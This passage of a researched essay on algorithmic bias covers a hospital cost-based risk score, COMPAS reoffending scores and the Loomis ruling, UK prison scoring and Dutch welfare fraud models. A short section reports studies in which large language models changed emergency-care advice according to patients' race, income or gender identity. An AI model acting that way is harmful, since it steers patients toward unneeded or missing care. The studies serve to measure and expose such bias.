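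Two invented patients, Ann, who is white, and Beth, who is Black, both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. Ann sees her specialists on schedule, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Beth cannot easily leave work and misses some appointments, so her care costs $10,000. The model forecasts both costs exactly from last year's claims. If the hospital enrols everyone with a forecast above $11,000, Ann gets a nurse and Beth does not, although they are equally ill. If each further illness adds $2,000 to a patient's costs, Beth would need a fifth illness to match Ann's forecast.

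Both forecasts would be fine for an insurer setting next year's budget, but for a hospital looking for its sickest patients, Beth is a false negative. Leaving out race does not help her, because the model can still use her lower bills. A more accurate cost model would not help either, because it would only predict those low bills more precisely.

The hospital's data had the same pattern. Black patients cost more on average than white patients, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less. They still cost $1,144 less when the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which perhaps suggests they often got treatment late.

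In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus attribute the lower spending to systemic racism that impeded access to treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several ways this could happen. Poorer patients may struggle with transport, child care or time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less, partly because of past abuses such as the Tuskegee study. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. The hospital data cannot separate these causes, but any of them would lower the score of a patient who needed care and did not get it.

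By the usual test of a forecast, the score was close to fair. Statisticians call a score calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Write R for the score, C for the following year's cost, H for the number of chronic conditions and E for an average. The researchers found that

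E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white].

The second result follows from the first because Black patients cost less at the same level of illness. If two groups have equal costs, the group that hospitals spend less on at each level of illness must be sicker. The score would therefore have been suitable for forecasting a budget, but hospitals misallocated care when they used it to measure need.

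### Changing what the model predicts

Cost was an understandable choice because the programmes partly aim to save money and insurers already hold good records of spending. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But according to the evidence, these programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent patients from suddenly getting worse, and they increase spending on services such as primary care and help at home. A patient whose care is expensive but stable may gain less from a nurse than one who keeps missing appointments.

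To test how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, on two thirds of their data. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They tested the models on the remaining third and looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores under each.

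| The model predicted | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but that group then accounted for 12.1 per cent of spending instead of 16.5 per cent. A hospital that mainly wants to find its most expensive patients would have reason to prefer the cost model, but it should not then describe the programme as care for those who need it most.

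The 26.7 per cent is well below the 46.5 per cent in the simulation, perhaps partly because the simulation used patients' recorded illnesses, while a working model has to predict them. Neither figure is necessarily right, because the number of chronic conditions is itself a crude proxy that counts an underactive thyroid and heart failure equally. It also depends on diagnosis. If Beth has a fifth illness that no doctor has found, a model trained on diagnoses will miss it too, so the study may have understated the gap. Ideally a hospital would predict how much each patient would benefit from the programme, but that requires estimating how the patient would do with and without it. Health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

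The inputs may matter as well as the target. People who live far from a clinic, for example, may have lower bills without being any healthier, so adding distance to a model would improve a forecast of cost but could worsen a ranking by need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the hospital case to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a model identifies.

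Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they made many of the enrolment decisions. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had kept its enrolment rate at each score but picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. If it had instead picked those with the most predicted illness, the figure would have been 26.9 per cent. The comparison leaves out some practical reasons for enrolling or not enrolling a patient, but it gives little support to the idea that a doctor's review makes a biased score safe.

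Changing what the algorithm predicted worked better. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then kept the same inputs and training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. This was a test on past data, and the researchers described adding the change to the product as a future goal.

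### Testing medical language models with patient labels

AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that some doctors now use chatbots for tasks such as writing to patients and appealing insurance decisions. Large language models can also suggest how urgently to treat someone or which tests to order. Unlike the cost score, they work from written descriptions that often include details about who the patient is. Researchers can therefore change those details, keep the symptoms the same, and see whether the advice changes.

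Omar, Soffer and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, published in Nature Medicine as *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background, such as race, income, housing or gender identity. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six per model for each version of a case.

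Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports on the institution's own study of nine models, all of which sometimes changed their advice based on the patient's background. The changes affected the urgency of treatment, the choice of tests, the treatment itself and referrals for mental health assessment. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often than the cases called for. They also recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as rich.

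Not every difference of this kind is a bias. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer, because the patient has nowhere to recover. It is much harder to think of a medical reason why a high income should lead to a scan. It can also be unclear which group is harmed, since an unnecessary scan or psychiatric referral can hurt a patient, and so can going without a necessary one.

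The experiment measured the models' advice, and no patient's treatment depended on it. A doctor who has examined the patient may ignore a strange suggestion, but a hospital that uses a model to rank patients on its waiting list could delay someone's treatment before any doctor has seen them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

Experiments that change a label can also miss some kinds of discrimination. Kusner and Loftus point out that few aspects of a person's background are as easy to vary as a name, so these experiments can underestimate the problem. The hospital score is an extreme case because race was not an input. Changing Beth's recorded race from Black to white would leave her score unchanged, so the model would pass the test and still rank her below Ann.

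Researchers have started to vary other details. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used 100 synthetic emergency cases to examine whether advice depends on the amount of clinical detail as well as on the description of the patient. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 characteristics, each with a positive and a negative wording. Such pairs can help show whether a model reacts to what a note says about a patient's circumstances or only to the fact that it mentions them.

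### What US law asks of hospitals

The main US rule on such tools implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) forbids hospitals, insurers and other covered bodies to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use any of those characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

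The rule also covers tools that don't use AI. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that these include flowcharts that staff use to decide whom to treat first. This makes sense, because a bad flowchart can also deny patients care.

The duty to look for risky tools is narrower than the general ban because it depends on a tool's inputs. The cost score did not use race, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it today. The hospital might then check it for bias by age and sex and never compare Black and white patients. If the developer removed age and sex too, the hospital would no longer have to identify the tool, although its racial bias could remain and the general ban would still apply.

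Whether an unintended bias counts as a violation is also less certain now. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability for "disparate impact" under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to *HHS Restores Title VI's Promise of Equal Protection for All* (2026). Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The old rules covered conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination, according to LeadingAge's *HHS eliminates disparate impact provisions from Title VI regulations* (2026). HHS did not ask for public comment, and the change took effect immediately.

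The cost score clearly had a discriminatory effect, but there is no evidence that the developer intended it. The developer left out race and chose a prediction target that was standard in the industry. Section 1557 is a separate law with its own rule on decision tools, but its racial grounds and enforcement procedures come from Title VI. If officials or courts also require proof of intent under Section 1557, a patient like Beth would have little chance of winning a complaint, even with the full statistics.

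Hospitals also depend on what developers tell them. Federal certification rules required developers who supplied predictive tools with certified health software to provide detailed information about those tools, which officials call an AI "model card" (Covington, *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program*, 2026). In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the government's health IT office proposed removing these requirements entirely to reduce costs and burdens for developers and healthcare providers. According to Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026), the final rule of October 2026 kept most of the proposal's core objectives but significantly scaled back the overhaul.

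For the cost score, the most useful line on such a card would have been that "risk" meant next year's spending.

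## The COMPAS reoffending score in probation offices and courtrooms

COMPAS is an American scoring system that predicts whether people accused or convicted of a crime will reoffend. Probation offices use it to plan supervision and treatment, and some courts use it for bail and sentencing. In 2016 journalists reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high score indicated about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct, and which one matters depends on how a court or probation office uses the score.

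### How a treatment tool reached the courtroom

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the scores come from 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) explains that Northpointe designed the system to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Each report has a section on needs, such as housing, work or drug treatment. A separate section has three bars, on a scale of 1 to 10, showing the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

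At first, only probation and parole departments used risk assessment tools. The tools spread to sentencing as courts and legislatures looked for ways to reduce reoffending. The American Bar Association supported them partly because low-risk people can become more likely to offend when placed with higher-risk ones. A low score could keep low-risk people out of prison. Wisconsin chose COMPAS as the statewide tool for its corrections staff in 2012, and by 2016 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing. Before these tools, Bradley points out, officials had long settled questions such as the length of supervision by intuition or standard practice.

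Suppose Carl, a 23-year-old with four arrests, scores 8 out of 10 but would stay out of trouble. A probation officer who relies on the score might send him to a weekly course he doesn't need. A judge who relies on it might refuse him bail, and he could lose his job and his flat while he waits in jail for his trial. Now suppose Dan scores 2 but will go on to rob someone. In the probation office, he misses a course that might have changed his mind. At a bail hearing, the judge releases him, although detention would have stopped him at least until his trial.

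### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, studied the scores in Broward County, Florida, where officials used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched names and birth dates to court and jail records. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people whom they believed they could follow for two years.

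They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding minor matters such as traffic tickets. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, and they treated any higher score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, scored low | 532 | 461 |
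| New arrest, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. Counting only scores of 8 or more as a prediction of reoffending widened the relative gap in false positives to about three to one.

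Northpointe's reply concerns the last row, which shows that 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with a medium or high score had a new arrest. An official could therefore read such a score in roughly the same way for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who also criticised the investigation, checked individual scores and found them calibrated across races, much as the hospital's cost score was for spending. ProPublica had itself published the 63 and 59 per cent figures, so the two sides agreed on the data but disagreed about which comparison shows whether a score is fair.

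ProPublica made a mistake in building its data. It removed people without a new arrest if it could not follow them for two years, but wrongly kept some people with a new arrest whom it also could not follow that long. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake also affects precision, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

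Differences in criminal history explain some of the gap but not all of it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. This doesn't prove that the formula uses race. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula includes education and whether a defendant has a job, and either could partly stand in for race.

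### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's kind of fairness and ProPublica's usually cannot hold together. Her proof needs only four quantities for each group: the base rate, p; the precision, which she calls positive predictive value, or PPV; and the false positive and false negative rates, FPR and FNR. They are related by

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

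This is the precision formula from the bank example, rearranged. The middle factor, (1 − PPV)/PPV, is the number of wrong flags for each correct one. At a PPV of 0.6 it is 0.4/0.6, or two wrong flags for every three correct ones.

Now take two groups of 1,000 people and a system with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
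| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in the two groups, and the system misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The first group has more reoffenders, so the system flags more people correctly and, at the same reliability, more people wrongly. Those wrong flags are also spread over fewer people who would not reoffend. A better formula cannot remove this gap while keeping the other two measures equal, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or the groups have the same base rate of reoffending.

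In Broward County the measured base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because COMPAS was roughly equally precise for both groups, this difference made some imbalance in the errors certain, but the equation does not fix the size of that imbalance. If COMPAS had missed 28 per cent of white reoffenders, the same share as for Black reoffenders, and kept its precision of 59 per cent, the white false positive rate would have been 32 per cent instead of 23. The gap with Black defendants would have shrunk to about 13 percentage points.

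A court that wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping precision equal, would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black defendants who go on to reoffend. Alternatively, the court could set different thresholds for the two groups and let precision differ. She thinks this may be the better choice in some cases, since even a small difference in precision allows much more balanced error rates. But judges could then no longer read "high risk" the same way for everyone, and officials would have to treat defendants differently by race when applying the thresholds.

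### The use decides which error matters

Chouldechova links the error rates to punishment with a simple imagined policy. Everyone the system flags gets the longest penalty allowed, and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who will not reoffend, the average extra penalty for Black defendants is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the two false positive rates. If a flag meant six months in jail and no flag meant release, the Broward rates would give

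6 × (0.45 − 0.23) ≈ 1.3 months

of extra jail, on average, for Black defendants who were no danger to anyone. Some of them would serve six months and others none. For detention, then, ProPublica's comparison captures a serious injustice that Northpointe's leaves out.

If a probation office instead uses a flag to offer someone drug treatment or help finding a job, the people who lose most are those who will reoffend but get no offer. In the same table, they make up 48 per cent of white reoffenders and 28 per cent of Black ones, so white defendants now have the stronger complaint. Precision matters here too, because it is the share of places that go to people who need them.

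Flagging defendants at a lower score catches more reoffenders but also more harmless people. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and 15 times as much as a false alarm, or even more. Anyone who accepts the higher figures would choose a low threshold and flag many harmless people. That might be reasonable if the score decides who gets a place on a course. Using it to jail people requires a judgement about how many months in jail for harmless people are worth one prevented crime, and a software company should hardly make that judgement by deciding where "medium" risk begins.

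### Arrests are a poor measure of crime

All these figures use a new arrest as a proxy for a new crime, much as the hospital used spending as a proxy for illness. The proxy is weak because police leave many crimes unsolved and can arrest people who have done nothing. US police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015, according to the federal statistics that Chouldechova cites, so some of the "false positives" in Broward County probably did reoffend without getting caught.

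Using arrests as a proxy for reoffending distorts comparisons between groups if police catch offenders in one group more often. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 200 of the offenders there, but arrest only 100 in the second. The recorded reoffending rates are 20 and 10 per cent, although the true rate is 40 per cent in both. A model trained on these records would treat living in the first neighbourhood as a sign of higher risk, and a test against the same records would appear to confirm this.

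This also weakens the interpretation that unequal errors merely reflect unequal offending. The equation holds for whatever outcome is used. If policing accounts for part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent, it also accounts for part of the imbalance in errors, and the Broward data cannot show how much.

### What Eric Loomis could not see

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the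 seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

Loomis could see the bars and 21 of the questions with their answers, including that he had 12 previous arrests. Neither he nor the judge could see how the program weighed the answers, because Northpointe treated this as a trade secret. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether the program was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also said the program counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. Nobody in the courtroom could check the formula to see who was right.

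Eric Loomis argued that the use of his COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to due process, which includes being able to check the information behind a sentence. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley reasoned that he could verify the answers used to calculate the scores and argue that other facts made the scores wrong. That protects a defendant from data-entry errors, such as 12 arrests recorded instead of 2. It is much less useful against a bad formula, since a defendant who does not know the weights cannot show that the program gave a factor too much importance. The court also accepted the use of sex because it made predictions more accurate, and noted that the trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score.

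The ruling allows judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting the terms of probation, or assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it cannot be the deciding factor on community supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that includes the scores has to state these limits, along with five warnings:

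- The developer has kept secret how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores describe groups of offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- It compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.
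- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments to use in treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court's line is hard to maintain in practice, because a judge who decides that a man cannot live safely in the community has, in most cases, decided to send him to prison. The warnings are honest but also hard to apply, because a judge who reads that a score may be too high for minority defendants does not learn how much to lower it. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by the developer of COMPAS under its current brand, equivant, presents the ruling as affirming the tool's use in sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, which left the state ruling in force.

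### Whether the secrecy bought any accuracy

Trade secrecy might be easier to defend if the hidden formula predicted much better than anything public. In Broward County, COMPAS was right for about 65 per cent of ProPublica's 7,214 defendants. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether people with no special training could match that. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants, with age, sex, charge and criminal record but not race. The participants guessed whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. The majority guess for each defendant was right 67 per cent of the time.

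Dressel and Farid then built a standard statistical model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was also about 67 per cent accurate. Although the participants had not been told the defendants' race, their errors were also unequal, with a false positive rate of 37 per cent for Black defendants and 27 per cent for white ones.

Northpointe's parent company replied that most of the 137 questions concern an offender's needs and that the risk score uses only six inputs, so the comparison was less uneven than it looked. That answers the charge that COMPAS wastes 135 questions, but it makes keeping the formula secret harder to justify, because a formula with six inputs would fit on a page.

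A stronger reply to Dressel and Farid comes from *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), in which Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with lay people and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after each guess whether it was right, which judges rarely learn. Without this feedback, people did considerably worse than statistical models. The models also did better than people when both had more detailed information about each offender, and on the three other data sets the team examined. Chouldechova likewise points to a large body of research in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals. The evidence therefore supports using some formula, but it does not show that the formula has to be secret.

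Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, makes that case in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow from start to finish. Her example for Broward County predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the county's data. Rudin also objects to the common alternative of using a second program to explain a complicated model's outputs, because the explanation can misrepresent what the model does.

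With Rudin's rules, Loomis would have known at once how the formula used his sex. A defendant whose record contained an error could see whether correcting it would change the prediction. Companies have less reason to develop such models because a formula everyone can read is harder to sell, but a state could pay for one and publish it. Defendants cannot change their age or erase a conviction, which limits the gaming that critics fear from a public formula.

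Simple rules may be less accurate in tasks with richer data, such as reading medical scans, and Rudin's example still predicts arrests, which are a distorted measure of reoffending. It would count a first-time defendant of 19 as a likely reoffender only because he is young and male, though everyone in court could see this and argue about it.

### Scoring prisoners in England and Wales

Similar scores remain in heavy use in Britain. According to *UK*, a 2025 article by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, the prison and probation services used a system called OASys to complete 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025. Its scores inform decisions about bail, sentencing, the type of prison someone goes to, and which education and rehabilitation programmes are open to them. One formula estimates the chance of reoffending from age, sex, offence and criminal record. Others combine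 that estimate with staff ratings of matters such as housing, drug use, temper and attitudes.

This system is less secret than COMPAS, since the Ministry of Justice has published some of the formulas. But publishing them does little for prisoners who have trouble correcting the information that goes into them. Several told Statewatch that their files listed the wrong offences or a false link to a gang, and one said that after he challenged a higher risk score, staff treated the challenge as a sign of offending behaviour. The Prison Reform Trust (2025), a charity that advises prisoners, reports that staff copy inaccurate information from one OASys report into the next, which makes the original error difficult to trace.

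An official evaluation, which Computer Weekly dates to 2015, found that OASys predicted reoffending less accurately for Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white ones. Some of these differences remained after the evaluators accounted for differences in risk profiles. Lower accuracy alone doesn't show whether the scores for those groups were too high or too low, but offenders as a whole reoffended significantly less than predicted. Overprediction matters because a high score can lead to a stricter prison or a later release.

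Prisons also use newer tools. The Digital Categorisation Service recommends a security category for each prisoner, which staff can confirm or override. Another tool estimates how many violent incidents a prisoner is likely to be involved in over the next year and supports about 133,000 security decisions annually. The over-representation of minority ethnic and Muslim men in higher security categories rose slightly, but the prison service found that the categorisation tool did not appear to be the cause. The Prison Reform Trust replies that the bias may enter earlier, through intelligence reports that prisoners cannot effectively challenge. A tool that repeats an existing inequality would pass a test that only measures whether it has increased. The ministry says it thoroughly evaluated the violence tool for bias, but its public record of the tool doesn't include the results.

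The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both houses of Parliament, took up the issue in September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists the use of AI to profile prisoners "in ways which disproportionately affect Black and Minority Ethnic people" among the harms that witnesses described. The committee did not test the tools itself. It concluded more generally that people often do not know when AI affects them, and that gaps in the law can leave them without redress.

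The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a dedicated AI law that would put heavier duties on riskier uses and require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Its report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), also names "inappropriate use of profiling" as a candidate for an outright ban, with the details left to a public consultation. So the proposals do not settle whether prisons could keep using OASys, whereas EU law already prohibits some predictions of crime. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people subject to significant AI decisions would be entitled to a full and comprehensible explanation of what the system is for. Seeing the entries behind the score and having a way to correct them would help a prisoner more than knowing what the system is for.

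The committee also says that having a human in the process does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. This matters for the prison tools because their official safeguard is that staff can override a recommendation. The Prison Reform Trust notes that local managers must check these decisions for bias under prison policy, which gives no indication of how they will learn to do it. The Ministry of Justice has been testing a replacement for OASys since December 2024 and planned to introduce it nationally in 2026.

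## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands

Benefit offices cannot examine every claim closely, so Dutch authorities have used risk scores for more than 20 years to help choose which ones to investigate. The score usually only selects people for an official to check, but a family's payments can stop during the check. One such system played a part in a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021. Amsterdam later tried to build a fair system, but gave up after testing it on real applicants.

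### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state covers part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to as much as 96 per cent for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so some parents have to pay money back.

In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, introduced a model that scored applications and renewals by how likely they were to be incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model, drawing on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority and on parliamentary documents. The developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with ones judged incorrect, and used several dozen risk factors. Each factor that applied to an applicant added points, and the total was the risk score. The system approved low-scoring applications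 automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant. It could also adjust itself as new cases came in.

One of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens got higher scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because if two applicants differed only in citizenship, the non-citizen would have scored higher. Parents who were not Dutch could claim the benefit if they lived in the country legally and were working or studying.

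The civil servant who reviewed a file could see that it had scored high but not why, and so had good reason to keep looking for a mistake. A reviewer who knew that some of the points came from the applicant's citizenship might have discounted them.

The tax authority stopped parents' payments as soon as the system selected them. It asked them for more evidence but consistently refused to explain what was wrong or missing. A missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' share of the costs was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments.

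Two hypothetical families each spend €15,000 a year on childcare and forget to sign the contract. The low-income family received 96 per cent of the cost, so it has to repay €14,400. The high-income family has to repay €5,000 for the same mistake. If an official also labelled them as fraudsters, the tax authority would presume intent or gross negligence without checking, because each owed more than €3,000, and neither family could then pay in instalments.

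None of these rules came from the model. The government began its harsh approach to childcare benefit fraud in 2011, two years before the tax authority started using the model. The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods, so it had an incentive to reclaim money whether or not the accusations were right. Officials singled out foreigners manually, too. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

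If the tax authority had picked files at random, a selected family with an unsigned contract would still have faced ruin. The model made foreign parents more likely to be selected, and no one involved could see why. Under milder rules, the tax authority would have used the same biased score to ask foreign parents for missing signatures more often than other parents. That would still have been discrimination, but few if any families would have lost their homes because of it.

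The number of victims does not measure the harm done by the model alone, and Amnesty does not claim that it does. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation of Dutch welfare algorithms by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims of the benefits system as a whole. Some had lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages had broken up. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 and admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with foreign or dual nationality.

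### Why a court stopped SyRI

The Hague District Court (2020) considered whether the state could score people with a model that nobody outside could inspect. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) let government bodies combine 17 categories of personal data to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The model gave points for each risk indicator and flagged people above a cut-off. One warning sign was having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering multiple vehicles within a short time. After a further review, an inspectorate could file a risk report on a flagged person and keep it for two years.

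Civil society groups and a trade union federation sued. The state said SyRI merely used a simple decision tree to compare existing facts, but refused to disclose the model or its indicators because people could then adjust their behaviour. The court said it could not check the state's description.

The judges accepted that fraud cost the state hundreds of millions of euros a year or more, and that fighting it could justify linking files. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, requires a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The SyRI law gave no information about how the model worked or which facts could justify calling someone a higher risk. It did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed. The court could not see how anyone could defend themselves against such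 a report.

Officials had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. The court saw a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background. Because the court could not tell whether the safeguards prevented this, it did not find that SyRI discriminated. Its main objection was that SyRI was not transparent or verifiable, according to *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the Hague District Court's summary of the ruling.

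The Wisconsin Supreme Court responded to the secrecy of COMPAS by requiring written warnings, while the Dutch court declared that the SyRI law had no binding effect. One difference is that Eric Loomis knew about his score and could check his answers. The Dutch state had some reason to worry about cheating, because a fraudster who knows about the garage indicator can rent garages elsewhere, but this is a weaker reason for giving the judges nothing they could verify. The ruling applied to the law in its current form, so it did not rule out a more open system.

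### What journalists found in Rotterdam

Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *Rotterdam Risk Score*. Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, used freedom of information laws to obtain the model, its code and its training data. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* says the inputs included people's mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds clothing and fluency in Dutch, and says the model targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

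Fluency in Dutch is an obvious proxy for ethnicity. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified such biases before using the model, just by examining its categories. A list of inputs would certainly have given cause for concern here. But it would not have shown how large the differences in scores were, and people reading such a list can miss a proxy that looks harmless, such as the hospital algorithm's use of cost. To measure the differences and find hidden proxies, the city needed to compare results between groups, and it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to do so.

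### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam had also used a scoring system, the Fraud Scorecard, which counted gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood as risk factors. Until 2007, the city's policy was to visit every welfare applicant at home. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to take over from caseworkers the first screening of applications, which determines which ones go to investigators.

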